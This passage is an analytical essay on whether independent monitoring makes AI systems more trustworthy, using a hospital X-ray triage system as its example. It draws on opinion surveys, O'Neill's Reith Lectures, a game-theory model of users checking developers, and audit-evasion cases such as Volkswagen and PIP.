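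*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, carried out for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or more.

But when Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who gave another answer chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may distrust everyone on the list. The question was also about who should run powerful AI, not who should check it.

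Other American polls had similar results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults supported compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. The 61% for technology companies looks high, since Gallup (2026) reports that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI. Small differences in wording probably explain some of the gap.

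### Why these answers say little about behaviour

People can say that monitoring would make them more willing to trust a system without having to act on it. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The surveys are weaker evidence still, because they asked people to predict a change in their intentions rather than measuring one.

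The Melbourne survey shows how far attitudes to AI can differ from behaviour. Of the people surveyed, 54% were wary of trusting AI, but 66% used it regularly. Two in three employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey also found that 83% of people knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, so a safeguard that would reassure them may have no effect because they never hear of it.

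Patients often have no choice. Someone with chest pain won't look for another hospital just because this one lacks an independent auditor.

A hospital could measure behaviour directly if it lets patients refuse to have the system sort their X-rays. It could randomly give half of them a leaflet that describes the monitoring and the other half a leaflet that doesn't, then count the refusals in each group. If the monitoring leaflet cut refusals from 4% to 2%, the hospital would need about 1,140 patients per leaflet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 X-rays a day, that would take about five days. The result would show only whether the leaflet persuades people, and a well-written leaflet about a useless monitor might persuade them just as well.

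### O'Neill's objection

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more checking can reduce trust. Her examples were doctors, teachers and civil servants, who had to meet more and more targets and fill in more forms. Officials chose indicators that were easy to measure, and professionals then worked to improve the indicators instead of serving patients or pupils. She also thought that transparency does little to reduce mistrust, because it removes secrecy but not deception. People who know everything they write will become public may write more evasively.

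O'Neill also noted that we don't need trust where we have proof. This seems right for the hospital, but the patient still has to trust that the hospital has measured the X-ray system and would act on a bad result.

Some evidence supports the claim that indicators distort professional work. Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of the state's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. These are the doctors' own reports, but published death rates give surgeons an obvious incentive to avoid patients who are likely to die.

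Monitoring can't discourage an X-ray system, but the people around it can still react as the surgeons did. If the hospital publishes the system's sensitivity, a manager could raise the figure by declaring that images from portable scanners fall outside the operating conditions. Patients who are too ill to move would then lose the benefit of the system. The hospital should therefore publish the number of excluded images next to the sensitivity figure.

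O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but in a form she called "intelligent accountability". In this form, independent people with enough time and experience judge the work and report on it, and the public can question those who make claims. A safety case that an expert reads critically is much closer to this than a dashboard with 40 indicators.

### Trust as checking less often

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust differently, as checking on someone less often. Trust is then compatible with monitoring, because a person who trusts a system may still check it now and then.

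Their model is a game between users and developers. A developer provides either a safe system, which costs more to provide, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. A user meets the same developer for several rounds and follows one of five strategies. The main simulations have ten rounds, and in each round a safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one does harm worth 0.8. The payoffs below are averages per round, calculated from the model's formulas, for checks that cost 0.1 or 1.

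| Strategy | What the user does | Checks cost 0.1: safe / unsafe developer | Checks cost 1: safe / unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the system and never checks | 4.00 / −0.80 | 4.00 / −0.80 |
| Never adopt | Stays away | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Checks every round and stops using the system after an unsafe one | 3.90 / −0.18 | 3.00 / −1.08 |
| Trust after good behaviour | Plays tit-for-tat until three safe rounds in a row, then checks a quarter of the time | 3.95 / −0.18 | 3.53 / −1.08 |
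| Distrust after bad behaviour | Plays tit-for-tat until three unsafe rounds in a row, then stays away and checks a quarter of the time | 3.90 / −0.13 | 3.00 / −0.56 |

If each check lowers a user's payoff only slightly, users who check lose almost nothing with a safe developer and avoid most of the harm from an unsafe one. Once a check lowers the payoff by more than 0.72, tit-for-tat does worse than never checking, even with an unsafe developer.

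Whether developers profit more from safe or unsafe systems depends on how many users check. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. With a small penalty of 0.1, an unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from a user who checks and leaves after the first round. If everyone uses the system at first, safety is therefore more profitable when at least about 11% of users check. But each user does better by leaving the checking to others, and if too many do so, unsafe development becomes more profitable again.

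Simulations by Bashir and colleagues show this. When the cost of checking was low, developers adopted safe practices and kept to them. When a check cost 0.5, developers and users went through cycles of safety, complacency and renewed distrust. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted the technology without checking, developers exploited this, and users then gave up on it. In simulations where users and developers learned by trial and error, safe development survived at higher checking costs because a few users kept checking.

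In the mathematical analysis, wide use of safe systems is a stable outcome only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety. Otherwise, developers end up building unsafe systems, and nobody uses them unless even an unsafe system has some benefit, in which case everybody does. The cost of checking doesn't change which outcomes are stable, but it affects which one users and developers reach.

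Several assumptions limit what a hospital can take from this:

- A developer is safe or unsafe for the whole game. The model therefore leaves out the developer who behaves well until users trust it and then cuts corners in an update.
- A check always gives the right answer. In reality a radiologist can overlook a missed lung.
- Tit-for-tat users keep paying for checks after they stop using the system, which makes checking look more expensive than it need be.
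- All users are alike, and regulators appear only as a fixed penalty.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge the last of these and the lack of hidden information. The model also contains no data on real people, so its thresholds of 0.72 and 11% are illustrations, not estimates.

The model also can't be used to answer O'Neill's main complaint, because it gives checks a cost but assumes they never distort anyone's work. It does show why some checking has to continue after trust is established, which she says less about. Checking an X-ray system would cost a patient far too much, but one auditor can check on behalf of everybody. If an audit costs 30,000 euros a year and the hospital takes 500 X-rays a day, the audit costs about 16 cents an image.

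### Selective disclosure and monitoring for show

What a hospital publishes about its system can mislead even if all of it is true. For example, "99.8% of unflagged images show no collapsed lung" sounds impressive even though the figure is high mainly because the condition is rare. Cruise's robotaxi executives likewise relied on a video and never said aloud that their car had dragged a woman.

Reporting only the best result is also an effective way to persuade buyers. Suppose a system has a true sensitivity of 85% at each of 20 hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 50 collapsed lungs. The best of the 20 results will usually be between 92% and 96% by luck alone. If the developer advertises only that result, buyers will expect the system to miss far fewer collapsed lungs than it does.

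The pharmaceutical industry has reported tr results selectively on a large scale. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the full set that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Companies had left most of the others unpublished or presented them as successes, so 94% of the published trials appeared positive. Turner's group could discover this only because the regulator had a complete list of trials. The same comparison would be possible for medical AI if developers had to enter each test in a public register before it began.

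Monitoring for show is harder to detect because the procedures exist. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. A notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected the company regularly, but it announced its visits and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers in West Virginia measured emissions on the road and found that one model released 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

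In both cases, the companies knew when the inspectors were looking. An auditor of the X-ray system should therefore choose the days and the images without telling the hospital or the developer in advance.

An outsider without access can still ask for a few numbers:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How many cases does the figure cover, and which did you leave out? | A percentage without counts |
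| Who chose the measure and the period, and when? | Someone chose them after seeing the results |
| How often has the alarm gone off? | Never |
| What did you change because of it? | Nothing |
| Who pays the auditor, and who can stop publication? | The developer, in both cases |
| Has this auditor ever failed anyone? | No, or nobody will say |

The alarm is a particularly good test because even a working alarm sometimes goes off falsely. The one described earlier, with its threshold at 4, should do so about twice a year, so the chance of two years without a single alarm is only about 2%. If the hospital reports two years without an alarm, either it was lucky or the alarm wasn't working.

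Figures that hardly vary are suspicious for the same reason. With 300 collapsed lungs a month and a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured sensitivity should often be two points higher or lower. The chance that all 12 monthly figures fall within half a point of 90% is about one in 50 million. A patient is unlikely to work this out, but a journalist or a patients' association could do so in an afternoon if the hospital published its monthly counts.
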